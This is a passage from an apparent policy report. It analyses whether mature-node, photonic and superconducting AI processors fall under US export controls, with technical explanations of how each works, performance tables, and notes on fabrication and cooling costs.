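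An older Chinese design is a better example of mature-node stacking than Wei's. In 2022, Alibaba and the memory company Xi'an UniIC described a chip that bonded 55 nm logic to 25 nm DRAM and reached a memory bandwidth of about 1.4 terabytes per second. They built it for recommendation systems, which look up a lot of data and do relatively little arithmetic. Its bandwidth is about 40 times that of the first TPU, but 55 nm logic could not do enough arithmetic to train a large model efficiently.

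### Which designs meet the manufacturing triggers

The table shows how the manufacturing triggers apply to each design and lists its TPP, which determines whether the finished chip falls under 3A090. The transistor counts are based on the density of TSMC's 16 nm process for the simulated 12 nm chips and on 33 million transistors per square millimetre for Wei's.

| Design | Advanced-node chip? | Transistors that count | TPP |
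|---|---|---|---|
| First TPU, original or enlarged | No, planar 28 nm | None | 736 or 1,900 |
| Mythic M1076 | No, planar 40 nm | None | About 200 |
| Alibaba and UniIC stack | No, 55 nm logic and 25 nm DRAM | None | Not published |
| IBM's analogue chip | Probably, 14 nm | Well under 30 billion | About 500 |
| Simulated 12 nm chips | Yes | 14 and 24 billion | 5,000 and 9,400 |
| Wei's proposal | Yes, both dies | At most 28 billion per logic die | 1,900 if the speed is for 16 bits |
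| Ascend 910C | Yes, 7 nm class | Over 30 billion | 12,500 |

The enlarged TPU also stays outside 3A090 if the density test does not apply to planar dies, which seems the most natural reading. The same would be true of a version on 22 nm FD-SOI, which is most likely planar too.

IBM's chip is probably covered because the digital circuits around its arrays are 14 nm logic. But the definition of an advanced node has no test for phase-change memory, so a company could argue that the chip is mainly a memory and therefore not covered.

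Both dies in Wei's "fully home-grown" design meet the definition, because the logic is made at 14 nm and the 18 nm DRAM has cells small enough to qualify. A factory making either die would need a licence for every item it bought that is subject to the EAR. SMIC already makes chips at nodes smaller than 14 nm, so Wei's plan depends on production that the controls restrict but have not stopped.

The transistor-count threshold would miss the simulated 12 nm chips, as it misses Groq's processor. Each has a TPP above 4,800 but fewer than 30 billion transistors.

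A Chinese factory that makes only mature chips could buy most of the equipment for the first three designs without a licence, though the stack might require some controlled packaging tools and design software. A buyer would get the most from these processes by running trained models on many digital 28 nm chips. Fast memory would be the hardest part to obtain.

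## Photonic processors

A photonic processor uses light for some of its arithmetic, usually multiplying a vector by a matrix, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. The light travels through structures far larger than a modern transistor, so a factory that cannot make 14 nm chips can still make these structures. JawaPos' *Tak Lagi Andalkan Chip Konvensional, Tiongkok Kembangkan Komputasi Cahaya untuk AI* reported in June 2026 that China was building an optical-computing laboratory for AI while under chip restrictions. But the photonic processors that run AI models also contain ordinary electronic chips, so how much the controls restrict them depends on how advanced those chips need to be.

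### Multiplying with light

The simplest designs represent numbers by brightness. Suppose the input vector is (0.5, 1) and the matrix has rows (0.8, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.6).

1. A converter turns each digital input into a voltage, and a modulator uses the voltage to set the brightness of a laser beam. The first beam has brightness 0.5 and the second has brightness 1.
2. Each beam splits into two equal branches, one for each row of the matrix, with brightness 0.25 and 0.5 respectively.
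3. A second modulator in each branch lets through a fraction of the light equal to one weight. In the first row, this leaves 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. In the second, it leaves 0.1 and 0.3.
4. A photodetector for each row collects both branches and produces a current proportional to the total, 0.3 or 0.4.
5. An amplifier doubles the currents to make up for the splitting, and another converter turns the results, 0.6 and 0.8, back into digital numbers.

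Brightness cannot be negative, so designers often represent a signed weight as the difference between two detectors.

Other designs use interference. A Mach–Zehnder interferometer mixes two beams, delays one of them slightly and mixes them again. The delay determines how much light leaves through each exit. The amplitudes of the light waves represent the numbers, and a wave shifted by half a cycle represents a negative number. With a delay of about 74 degrees, where a full cycle is 360, one interferometer multiplies by the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6), so the same input gives 1.1 and −0.2. A detector measures only brightness, which is the square of the amplitude, so the device has to compare the second output with a reference beam to recover the minus sign.

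One interferometer can only apply matrices that preserve the total light. *Metadevices that compute* (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026) explains that engineers apply a general matrix by factoring it into three parts, *U*Σ*V*†. A mesh of interferometers applies *V*†, attenuators dim each beam according to Σ, and a second mesh applies *U*. For *N* inputs and *N* outputs, this takes about *N*² devices, so a 128 × 128 matrix needs about 16,384.

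### Fabrication

Photonic processors usually use light with a wavelength of 1,550 nm, which shortens to about 450 nm inside silicon. A waveguide much narrower than half that barely confines the light, so silicon waveguides are typically 450 to 500 nm wide. An interferometer can be hundreds of micrometres long, and a 5 nm process would not make either component smaller.

Foundries therefore make photonic chips on old processes. Tower Semiconductor, an Israeli foundry, offers a 180 nm process, and GlobalFoundries offers processes at 90 nm and 45 nm. *GlobalFoundries Fotonix, The Leading Silicon Photonics Foundry For Co-packaged Optics And Processing* (Patel, 2022) described the GlobalFoundries processes as leading the field. The 45 nm process puts optical and digital circuits on the same 300 mm wafer but needs an external laser, according to *GF Fotonix Unites CMOS, Photonics* (Moyer). The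 process uses planar transistors.

Some newer devices use thin-film lithium niobate, a crystal whose refractive index changes almost instantly under a voltage. It makes faster modulators than silicon does. *120 GOPS Photonic tensor core in thin-film lithium niobate* describes a device that has only two modulators, a laser and a receiver, and can change its weights 60 billion times per second.

Most of the machines used to make photonic processors fall below the limits in the US equipment controls. A dry 193 nm lithography machine, which BIS's resolution formula excludes from 3B001, easily prints waveguides and the 100 to 200 nm gaps between them. The overlay limits of 1.50 and 2.40 nm matter little, because optical layers usually tolerate larger errors. Better machines would still help, since a 1 nm change in a waveguide's width can shift the operating wavelength of a small ring-shaped device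 by about 1 nm. Designers correct these shifts with tiny heaters, which use power continuously.

The controls are more likely to affect packaging. Photonic processors perform best with the electronics directly above or beside the optics, and some use through-silicon vias. BIS restricts sales to China of the machines that etch the deepest of these vias, regardless of the chips' process node.

### The 2025 *Nature* processors

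Two companies published papers on large photonic processors in *Nature* in April 2025. One of them, Lightelligence, has its headquarters in Shanghai. Its processor, PACE, contains a 64 × 64 array of modulators and more than 16,000 optical components. *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency* (Hua, Divita et al., 2025) reports that PACE runs at up to 1 GHz, with a delay as short as 3 nanoseconds per cycle.

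PACE solves a kind of optimisation problem found in logistics. Each of its inputs is either light or dark, according to *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* (Dumé, 2025). Electronics compare each result with a threshold to produce a new set of ones and zeros, which go back through the optics until the answer settles. Lightelligence's staff say in *Recent breakthroughs in large-scale integrated photonic computing* (Liu, Hua and colleagues, 2026) that this is about 100 times as fast as a commercial GPU. The speed advantage comes from low delay on one kind of problem. PACE performs about 8 trillion operations per second, about an eleventh of the rate of Google's first TPU.

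The second company, Lightmatter in California, designed its processor for ordinary AI models. The processor has four 128 × 128 optical cores and performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, equivalent to 500 million matrix steps per second in each core. It ran the language model BERT, the image classifier ResNet and a program that plays Atari games. Liu and colleagues report that, without retraining, it reached 97.8 percent of the accuracy of 32-bit arithmetic on the CIFAR-10 image test.

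Lightmatter's chip did much worse on some language tasks. Heise's *First light processors operate AI efficiently* puts its accuracy on natural-language questions at just under 30 percent of a conventional processor's. Heise also quotes an outside physicist, Mario Chemnitz, who calculated that the chip was three times as fast as Nvidia's A100 and ten times as efficient. The published figures do not support this. The A100 performs 312 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second, almost five times as many as Lightmatter's chip, and is about as efficient. Chemnitz's complaint that Lightmatter had not disclosed enough about its system for a proper evaluation was better founded.

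### ACCEL, Taichi and LightGen

Chinese universities have reported much larger numbers. In 2023, researchers at Tsinghua University described ACCEL, a vision chip that sends an image through a patterned optical layer and passes the resulting currents to analogue electronics without first converting them to digital form. According to *All-analog photoelectronic chip for high-speed vision tasks*, it performs 4.6 quadrillion operations per second, more than 99 percent of them in the optics. If each counted as an 8-bit operation, ACCEL would have a TPP of about 37,000, close to that of a GB200 GPU.

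But ACCEL cannot do a GPU's work. Its optical layer always applies the same transformation, and the researchers count its operations as the number a digital processor would need to imitate that layer. ACCEL sorted pictures into three categories with 82 percent accuracy. Hadia and colleagues describe Taichi, a 2024 chip from Tsinghua that combines patterned layers with adjustable interferometers. They report that it classified images into about a thousand categories at 160 trillion operations per second per watt.

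LightGen, a photonic chip from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, generates images instead of classifying them. *All optical synthesis chip for large scale intelligent semantic vision generation* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reports that it was more than 100 times as fast and as efficient as leading electronic chips, measured from end to end. An end-to-end measurement is better evidence than an operation count because it covers a complete task. However, the tasks were all visual, including removing noise and changing an image's style. LightGen also has only millions of optical neurons, while a language model has billions of weights.

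### What the power figures include

The next table lists these systems alongside three electronic chips. Most of the optical figures come from Hadia and colleagues, who warn against ranking the devices, because researchers count operations and power differently.

| System | Electronic process | Operations per second (trillion) | Per watt (trillion) | What the power covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL | 180 nm | 4,550 | 74,800 | Light source, memory and control for one task |
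| PACE | 28 nm | 8.2 | 2.4 | Includes lasers; full wall power unclear |
| Lightmatter's processor | 12 nm | 65.5 | 0.8 | 78 W electrical and 1.6 W optical; memory unclear |
| Lithium niobate circuit (Hu and colleagues, 2025) | Not stated | 0.01 | 0.1 | Laser, with assumed costs for converters and memory |
| First TPU | 28 nm | 92 | 1.2 | Rated chip power |
| Nvidia A100 | 7 nm | 312 | 0.8 | Rated power, including memory |
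| Nvidia H100 | 5 nm class | 990 | 1.4 | Rated power, including memory |

PACE's lasers use more than 40 percent of its power, so leaving them out would raise its efficiency from 2.4 to 4.2 trillion operations per watt. Lightmatter's figure of 1.6 watts counts only the light. Lasers also use electricity that is not turned into light, and Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer* does not say whether the 78 watts includes it. The lithium niobate circuit has the most complete power figure and the lowest efficiency, but it is a tiny demonstration with one channel.

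### Results from 2026

The most ambitious system of 2026 comes from the British company Lumai, which sends light through open space inside a server instead of along waveguides. Lumai's *A first for optical compute* (2026) announced that its Iris Nova server ran versions of Meta's Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion weights in real time. Optics do the large matrix multiplications, and a digital processor does the rest. Lumai recommends the server for prefill, when a model reads its prompt, because the server can then reuse each set of weights for many tokens. Generating the answer depends mostly on fast memory, which optics do not provide.

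Lumai's *Designed for the Inference Era* gives no speed for Iris Nova, but sets a target for the next generation of a billion billion operations per second within 10 kilowatts. At 8 bits, that would be a TPP of 8 million. Nvidia's GB200 rack has a TPP of about 2.9 million and draws 145 kilowatts. If Lumai meets its target, two of its systems would exceed the 12 million that BIS treats as significant at an overseas data centre.

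University devices are much smaller. *A native signed incoherent photonic matrix core on thin-film lithium niobate* (2026) reports running a small version of BERT on a 16 × 16 core by splitting the model's matrices into tiles and processing them one after another. The model made much the same mistakes as an electronic version. *LightIN*, a programmable silicon chip, multiplied 4 × 4 matrices with a resolution of about 6 bits. The start-up Opticore has built a 256 × 256 processor in silicon with lithium niobate modulators (Hamerly, 2026, *Large-Scale Photonic Homodyne Tensor Processor*), which suggests that larger arrays are becoming practical.

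### Converters, noise and memory

An array of *N* × *N* weights performs 2*N*² operations in one step, but needs only *N* converters at its inputs and *N* at its outputs. If one input conversion and one output conversion together take an energy *E*, then

conversion energy per operation = *E* ÷ 2*N*

If *E* is 10 picojoules, a 16 × 16 array uses 0.31 picojoules per operation for conversion alone, while a GB200 GPU uses about 0.2 in total for an 8-bit operation. Conversion would take 0.04 picojoules per operation in a 128 × 128 array and 0.002 in Lumai's 2,048 × 2,048 design. This is why optics save energy mainly with large models and large batches, as *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) reports. In the vision processor proposed in *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026), the output converters use more energy than any other component.

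Larger arrays make precision harder to achieve. They lose more light, and each output is the sum of more products, so a converter with a fixed number of levels has to cover a wider range. Light is also noisy, because it arrives as separate photons. A detector that receives *n* photons on average has a random error of about √*n*, so each extra bit of precision takes four times as much light. Higher speeds leave less time to collect photons. In *On-chip 1 TOPS Hyperdimensional Photonic Tensor Core* (2026), accuracy at classifying flowers fell from 93.3 to 83.3 percent when the chip ran at twice the fastest data rate at which it had worked well.

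To preserve precision, Lightmatter uses a number format in which each block of values shares one scale, set by the largest value in the block. The processor also amplifies the optical result before converting it to digital form. Eightfold amplification, for example, recovers three of the least significant bits but risks cutting off the largest results. Lightmatter also points out that AI developers have moved from 32-bit numbers towards 4-bit ones, which suits optics. This is a good argument for inference but a weaker one for training, which usually needs more precision.

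Neural networks also need nonlinear steps, such as setting negative numbers to zero. Light beams mostly pass through each other without interacting, so nonlinear optics tend to take a lot of power. MIT EECS's *Photonic processor could enable ultrafast AI computations with extreme energy efficiency* describes how MIT researchers avoided this problem by diverting a little light to detectors that control the rest electrically. Their chip handles small networks, but most larger systems leave nonlinear steps to digital electronics.

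Size is another disadvantage. Each of Lightmatter's cores measures 14 by 24.96 mm, so the four together occupy about 1,400 square millimetres. They perform 0.05 trillion operations per second per square millimetre, compared with 0.28 trillion for the first TPU at 8 bits. Developers hope to close the gap by sending several colours of light through the same array at once, and Lightmatter's team thinks a single die could hold a 512 × 512 core.

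A photonic processor can take longer to load its weights than to use them. Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues built a processor with nine inputs and three outputs that takes 62 milliseconds to change all 27 of its weights (*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*, 2026). At that rate, going through 8 billion weights once would take about seven months. Lithium niobate can change weights millions of times as fast, but an electronic memory then has to supply them at the same rate.

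Lightmatter's processor also depends on conventional electronic memory, so faster arithmetic speeds up only part of the work, as in the *Defying Moore* estimates for newer nodes. Lightmatter lists a scalable, DRAM-like memory among the breakthroughs that future computers need, and says no clear practical solution exists yet.

### The electronic chips in photonic processors

PACE comes closest to falling entirely outside the manufacturing controls. If its 28 nm control chip is planar, as 28 nm chips normally are, neither that chip nor the optical chip is advanced-node, so the transistor count used in the controls is zero. A Chinese designer could then order both from a foreign foundry without triggering the foundry presumption. Lightelligence's newer Tianshu card, which has a 128 × 128 array, uses through-silicon vias (Lightelligence, 2026), so making it in China might involve a controlled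 etching machine.

Lightmatter's processor would trigger the presumption because its control logic is made at 12 nm. The package also has 50 billion transistors, nearly as many as an A100. If at least 30 billion of them are on the 12 nm dies, a foundry could not use the transistor count to overcome the presumption. Yet the processor's TPP is only about 1,050, below every threshold in 3A090, so the rule would cover a chip that is too slow to be an AI chip under BIS's own definition.

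Lightmatter could probably have used an older process for the electronics, but even at the density of Intel's 22 nm process, 50 billion transistors would fill almost four dies of the largest size. Google's TPU design on the same area of 28 nm silicon would perform about 930 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 155 trillion with 16-bit floating-point multipliers, without optics. A better design than Lightmatter's prototype might need far fewer transistors, but for now a buyer limited to mature processes would get more computing power from a digital chip.

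Whether the performance controls cover photonic processors is less certain. A photonic processor may fall outside 3A090 because that entry uses the word "digital". It may also fall outside the older optical entries if its laser is external or its results are converted back to electronic form. High-bandwidth memory is controlled separately, and a photonic processor for language models would need it as much as a 28 nm digital processor would.

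### Light as wiring

Optics are much closer to wide use for connecting electronic chips than for doing their arithmetic. Companies that set out to compute with light have found their nearest-term market in communication, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*. Lightmatter now says it is fully committed to connecting chips. Its Passage M1000 carries up to 114 trillion bits (about 14 terabytes) per second and has connections for 256 fibres. PIC Magazine's *Lightmatter announces Passage M1000 3D photonic superchip* reports that it uses GlobalFoundries' photonic process.

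At these speeds, copper cables work only over a metre or two. Nvidia can use copper for the main links inside a GB200 rack because all 72 GPUs are close together. A system with weaker chips needs more of them, so it soon fills several racks. Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 reportedly uses almost 7,000 optical modules, about 18 per processor, so that chips in different racks can exchange data directly. At 8 watts each, the modules would account for about a tenth of the system's power.

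Better links therefore make weak chips more useful, especially for training, in which chips constantly exchange data. They do not make arithmetic faster or more efficient, so a 28 nm cluster would still need several times the power of a modern one. In *China supercharges AI with 100-fold faster optical chip breakthrough*, Zhang (2026) reported that a Peking University team had connected standard electronic chips with an all-optical system and special algorithms. A hundredfold gain from links is plausible only if the chips had spent most of their time waiting for data, so it would not apply to work limited by arithmetic.

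Optical switches, which redirect light between fibres without converting it into electronic signals, could also make large networks cheaper to run. Google's switches have 136 ports. In October 2026, PsiQuantum, a quantum-computing company, showed a chip-based prototype that has eight ports and loses less light than rival switches (Downing, 2026, in *PsiQuantum turns its photonics know-how into an optical switch*).

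Optical links largely escape the node and transistor-count tests because their optical parts are made with mature processes. But fast modules often contain a signal-processing chip made at 7 or 5 nm, usually designed by the American companies Broadcom or Marvell. Some designs leave this chip out, which shortens their range and places stricter demands on the rest of the system.

### Production in China

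China already makes optical modules on a large scale. In July 2026, Zhongji Innolight, a major supplier to AI data centres, was considering an $8 billion share sale in Hong Kong (Dina, 2026, *Zhongji Innolight eyes $8bn Hong Kong IPO*). A smaller company, Beijing Haiguang Xinzheng, increased its revenue from 175 million yuan in 2023 to 1.22 billion in 2025, according to a press release on JCN Newswire. It develops its own silicon-photonics design kit, and SMIC is a shareholder. Lightelligence raised HK$2.5 billion in its Hong Kong listing in the first half of 2026 (Cheng, 2026, *Deal Analysis*).

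This industry gives Chinese companies experience with lasers, fibres and optical packaging, but a module has far fewer components to keep in tune than a processor. Lightmatter had to stabilise about a million components individually in its processor. Liu and colleagues list yield, packaging and long-term control among the main obstacles to commercial photonic computing.

Wafer supply is a smaller problem. A modest production line that processed 1,000 wafers (200 mm) a month could make almost 800,000 cores the size of Lightmatter's in a year, if every core worked. At Lightmatter's speed, those cores would have a total TPP of about 200 million, roughly that of 5,000 GB200 GPUs. Each group of four cores would still need control chips, memory and precise assembly, which would probably limit production long before the supply of optical wafers did.

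## Superconducting processors

A superconductor carries current without resistance when it is cold enough. Niobium, the usual metal in superconducting circuits, superconducts below about 9 kelvin (−264 °C), and engineers generally run the circuits at about 4 kelvin, the temperature of liquid helium. The circuits can run at tens of billions of cycles per second and use very little energy, but cooling them takes hundreds of times as much energy as they use.

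### How a Josephson junction switches

The basic switch is a Josephson junction, two pieces of superconductor with a barrier about a nanometre thick between them. Electrons cross the barrier in pairs, so a small current flows with no voltage across the junction. If the current exceeds a limit called the critical current, often about 0.1 milliamps, the junction emits a short voltage pulse and settles again. The area under the pulse is always the same:

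voltage × time = Φ₀ = *h* ÷ 2*e* ≈ 2.07 millivolt-picoseconds

Here *h* is Planck's constant and *e* is the electron's charge. A typical pulse is about 1 millivolt high and 2 picoseconds long. Its energy is roughly the critical current times Φ₀, or 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules.

Φ₀ is also the smallest amount of magnetic flux that a superconducting loop can hold, so engineers call it a flux quantum. When a junction in a loop switches, one flux quantum enters, and a current circulates in the loop without using power. The loop stores a 1 if it holds a flux quantum and a 0 if it is empty. A clock pulse then switches a second junction, which sends the flux quantum to the next gate as a voltage pulse.

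Designers have developed five families of logic from this idea. *Superconductor Digital Electronics* (Tolpygo 2016) reviews four of them. The fifth, pulse-conserving logic, comes from imec, a chip research institute in Belgium.

| Family | Power supply | What represents a bit | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSFQ | Direct current through resistors | A pulse or no pulse | Resistors use power even when the circuit is idle |
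| ERSFQ | Direct current through junctions and inductors | A pulse or no pulse | Extra inductors take up space |
| RQL | Alternating current | A pair of opposite pulses or none | Timing is hard to automate |
| Pulse-conserving logic | Alternating current | A pulse on one of two wires | Every signal needs two wires |
| AQFP | Alternating current | The direction of a current | Runs at only a few gigahertz |

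AQFP circuits change state gradually instead of in a sudden pulse, so they lose much less energy each time.

These circuits contain no transistors, so their transistor count under BIS's formula is zero and the test for non-planar transistors doesn't apply to them. Engineers call some Josephson junctions "planar", but *Planar Josephson junctions for sensors and electronics* (2025) warns that the word means something different for transistors. In a planar junction, the two electrodes lie side by side, while in the more common overlap junction, one sits on top of the other.

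### Making the circuits

Lincoln Laboratory, a US government-funded research centre run by MIT, makes its junctions from niobium in roughly this order:

1. Machines deposit a film of niobium and a thin film of aluminium. Oxygen turns the aluminium's surface into the barrier, and a second niobium film goes on top.
2. Etching cuts the upper film into small discs, each of which forms a junction.
3. The laboratory covers the junctions with silicon dioxide, polishes it flat, etches holes for connections and deposits niobium wiring. It repeats this for each layer of wiring.

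The laboratory's SFQ5ee process has eight niobium layers and features as small as 350 nm. A later Lincoln process reaches 150 nm, which made it the most advanced for superconducting electronics, according to *Development of Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions For a Ten-Superconductor-Layer Fabrication Process* (2023).

Finer lithography does not automatically shrink the junctions. A junction's area equals its critical current divided by its barrier's critical current density, and the critical current has to stay well above thermal noise. SFQ5ee has a density of 0.1 milliamps per square micrometre, so a junction with a critical current of 0.1 milliamps is 1.1 micrometres across. *Development of 15kA/cm² Fabrication Process for Superconducting Integrated Digital Circuits* (2023) describes a process at the Shanghai Institute of Microsystem and Information Technology, part of the Chinese Academy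 of Sciences, with a density of 0.15 milliamps per square micrometre. The same junction would then be about 0.9 micrometres across.

imec uses niobium titanium nitride, with barriers of amorphous silicon. This material withstands 420 °C, while niobium circuits tolerate only about 200 °C, too little for the standard insulators in chip factories. Kundu, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2024), in *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems*, report junctions 210 to 500 nm across and wires as narrow as 50 nm, on 300 mm wafers.

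Most of the equipment is ordinary chipmaking machinery. Lincoln Laboratory developed its junctions with the 200 mm production tools of a typical chip factory, according to *Fabrication Process and Properties of Fully-Planarized Deep-Submicron Nb/Al-AlOx/Nb Josephson Junctions* (2014). Dry lithography machines, which fall outside 3B001, can print 150 nm features. imec's process needs an immersion machine, but an older model meant for 28 or 40 nm chips is good enough. Unlisted Chinese factories can buy these older models without a US licence.

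The machines that deposit and polish the films probably fall under the general entry, 3B991. A factory that makes only superconducting circuits is not an advanced-node factory, so section 744.23 would not restrict its other supplies. But BIS controls the know-how through 3E003. It would also restrict some machines that etch through-silicon vias, which imec plans to use to stack dies.

Niobium supply is unlikely to limit China's production of superconducting processors. Most of the metal comes from Brazil, where the Chinese company CMOC owns a mine, and a chip needs only thin films of it.

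### Circuits that work

Single gates can be extremely fast. In 1999, researchers at Stony Brook University ran a simple circuit, which halves the rate of a stream of pulses, at up to 770 GHz. Large circuits are slower, and they are much less capable than their junction counts suggest. By 2018, Lincoln Laboratory had demonstrated circuits with close to a million junctions, at a density of 1.3 million per square centimetre (*Superconductor Electronics Fabrication Process with MoNₓ Kinetic Inductors and Self-Shunted Josephson Junctions*, 2018). These were shift registers, which pass bits along a line and do no arithmetic.

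Working processors are far smaller. *Interfacing Superconductor and Semiconductor Digital Electronics* (2026) cites two from Japan. MANA, a 4-bit AQFP processor from Yokohama National University, has just over 20,000 junctions, each using 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules per operation. Its data-processing circuits ran at up to 2.5 GHz, but the researchers tested the complete chip at only 100 kHz. The other, an 8-bit processor from 2022, runs at 57.2 GHz and uses 11.2 milliwatts. Even if it completed one multiply-accumulate per cycle, its TPP would be less than 1, compared with 736 for Google's first TPU.

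The most recent energy record is for another shift register. *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit* (2025) reports losses below the theoretical minimum for erasing a bit, which is about 4 × 10⁻²³ joules at 4.2 kelvin. This is possible because a shift register moves bits without erasing them. Ordinary arithmetic erases bits, so the result does not show that a processor could be as efficient.

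### The cost of cooling

A refrigerator has to do more work to remove heat from a colder place. Thermodynamics sets the minimum, with temperatures in kelvin:

watts of work per watt removed = (300 − 4.2) ÷ 4.2 ≈ 70

Real refrigerators need several times more. Large helium plants, such as those at particle accelerators, use roughly 300 watts per watt of heat removed. A small laboratory cooler can draw about 10 kilowatts to remove 1.5 watts, or about 7,000 watts per watt. With a refrigerator that uses *C* watts per watt removed, a superconducting chip saves energy only if a conventional chip uses more than 1 + *C* times as much energy for the same work.

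Nvidia's GB200 GPU uses about 0.8 picojoules per 16-bit multiply-accumulate. imec's circuit for the same operation has about 8,000 junctions. If each junction switches once and uses 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, the operation takes 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, or 1/500 of the energy the GPU uses. At MANA's energy per junction, it would take about 1/70,000.

| Refrigerator | Work per watt removed | Advantage with pulse logic | Advantage with AQFP |
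|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ideal | 70 W | 7 times | 1,000 times |
| Large helium plant | 300 W | 1.7 times | 240 times |
| Small laboratory cooler | 7,000 W | None (14 times worse) | 10 times |

Pulse logic therefore saves only a little energy, and only in a large installation. AQFP could save energy even with a small cooler, but it runs more slowly, so it needs many more circuits for the same throughput. The estimates understate the superconducting chips' energy use by leaving out memory, power distribution and heat that leaks in from outside, all of which add to the cooling load. They also assume that every junction switches in every operation, which overstates it.

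The 8-bit processor uses 0.2 picojoules per cycle, or about 59 picojoules when cooling by a large helium plant is included. That is around 300 times what the GPU uses for an 8-bit operation, although a general-purpose processor also spends energy on handling instructions.

### Projected AI systems

Kundu and colleagues at imec modelled a system of 64 superconducting processors. Each would have a 144 mm² computing die running at 30 GHz and performing 2.45 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives a TPP of about 39,000, nearly the same as a GB200 GPU's. In the model, the system trains large language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 of Nvidia's H100s. The GB200 has already reduced this lead, because it matches the projected processor's peak speed.

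imec had made and measured junctions, wires and capacitors, but not a processor like this. The paper also leaves the details of power use to later work, so it does not establish that the system would save electricity. One of its figures is probably a misprint. It puts more than 400,000 multiply-accumulate units on the die, which would take 3.2 billion junctions, while imec's target density allows about 580 million. About 40,000 units would fit and would give the stated speed.

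Snowcap Compute, an American start-up, wants to sell such processors. Its founders include Anna and Quentin Herr, who worked on imec's technology. Snowcap claims that its chips will deliver about 25 times the performance per watt of today's best chips, even after cooling, according to The Star's *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025). To achieve this with a large helium plant, the chip itself would have to use about 7,500 times less energy than a conventional one, a saving 15 times larger than the estimate for pulse logic above. Snowcap could reach its target more easily on work that leaves GPUs waiting for data. It planned a basic first chip by the end of 2026, with full systems to follow.

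Great Sky, another American start-up, announced a partnership with imec on 1 December 2026 to build proof-of-concept chips, according to Photonics Online's *Great Sky Partners With imec To Develop Next-Generation Superconducting AI Chips*. Great Sky's chips combine silicon transistors with superconducting circuits that form analogue neural networks and communicate by single photons. The company has tested its technology on data from a fusion reactor, a much smaller task than running a large language model.

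### Density, memory and data

In 2023, the densest superconducting circuits had about a thousandth as many junctions per unit area as the densest silicon chips had transistors, according to *Progress toward superconductor electronics fabrication process with planarized NbN and NbN/Nb layers* (2023). Inductors also limit density because they are hard to shrink. Each loop that stores a flux quantum needs an inductor, usually a length of wire.

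The target density for imec's superconducting circuits is 4 million junctions per square millimetre, still about 40 times below the density of 5 nm silicon. However, the circuits would run about 15 times as fast and produce so little heat that designers could stack many dies. *Inductorless Fast Phase Logic* (2026) proposes removing the inductors, which it estimates would raise density a hundredfold. Lincoln Laboratory's researchers argued in 2014 that low funding and poor access to modern tools had helped keep density almost flat for 25 years. Some of the density gap with silicon may therefore come from neglect, though thermal noise will still limit how small the junctions can get.

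*Scaling NbTiN-based ac-powered Josephson digital to 400M devices/cm²* (2023) lists power distribution and trapped magnetic flux among the main difficulties of building larger circuits. If each junction needs 0.07 milliamps of direct current, a million in parallel need 70 amps. Alternating current avoids this because the same current can pass through many gates in turn. Stray magnetic fields become trapped in the metal as it cools and disturb nearby gates, so designers add shielding and cut gaps in the films to hold the flux where it does no harm.

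Memory is harder to fix. imec's superconducting memory stores 4 megabytes per square centimetre, 600 times as much as earlier designs, but each cell is about 90 times as large as one in 5 nm silicon. Storing DeepSeek-R1's weights this way, at 8 bits each, would take about 17 square metres of chips, or some 240 wafers. In November 2026, WATTBA's *MIT bouwt geheugencel die in extreme kou werkt en zonder stroom onthoudt* reported that MIT researchers had built a cell from a superconducting layer between two magnetic ones. The cell keeps its bit without power, and rewriting it doesn't disturb neighbouring cells, but a useful memory needs billions of them.

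imec would instead keep the weights in ordinary DRAM at 77 kelvin, where cooling is much cheaper. The data then has to cross into the 4-kelvin part of the machine, and this link is the weakest part of the design. Kundu and colleagues give it a capacity of 30 terabytes per second, or 0.47 for each of the 64 processors. An H100 gets 3.35 terabytes per second from its memory. The projected training speeds assume 16 terabytes per second for each processor, 34 times the link's basic capacity.

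The basic figure of 30 terabytes per second may be too high. The design has 30,000 wires, each carrying a billion bits per second, which comes to 3.75 terabytes per second. All 64 processors would then share little more bandwidth than one H100 has. imec argues that it can add capacity as the system grows, but more copper wires would also carry more heat into the cold section. Signals from the superconducting circuits to silicon also need amplification, because superconducting circuits work at about 1 millivolt and silicon at about 700.

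### The September 2024 quantum and cryogenic entries

In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security added export controls on quantum computers and the equipment for building them. Some quantum computers also use superconducting circuits, but most of those work below 0.1 kelvin, so the new controls apply unevenly to classical superconducting processors, which work at 4 kelvin. The chip and cooler limits given below come from the eCFR.

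| Entry | What it covers | Relevance to classical logic at 4 K |
|---|---|---|
| 3A901.a | Conventional (CMOS) silicon chips designed to work at 4.5 K or below | Covers silicon control chips beside the processor, but not DRAM at 77 K |
| 3A901.b | Certain low-noise amplifiers designed to work below 1 K | Not needed |
| 3A904.a | Coolers that remove at least 600 microwatts at 0.1 K or below for more than 48 hours | Not needed |
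| 3A904.b | Two-stage pulse-tube coolers that remove at least 1.5 W at 4.2 K | Covers some coolers for small systems |
| 3B904 | Certain machines for testing chips on a cold wafer | Useful for developing any circuit that works only when cold |
| 4A906 | Quantum computers with at least 34 qubits and low enough error rates, and specially designed parts | Does not apply, unless the circuit is designed to control qubits |

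The cooler entry is poorly suited to large AI systems. By the estimate above, one of imec's computing dies would release about 1.9 watts, so it could need a cooler above the 1.5-watt limit. But a system of 64 dies would release about 120 watts, and its operator would probably use a large helium plant, which 3A904 does not list. The entry also omits Gifford–McMahon coolers, a common alternative to pulse tubes with similar cooling power at 4.2 kelvin.

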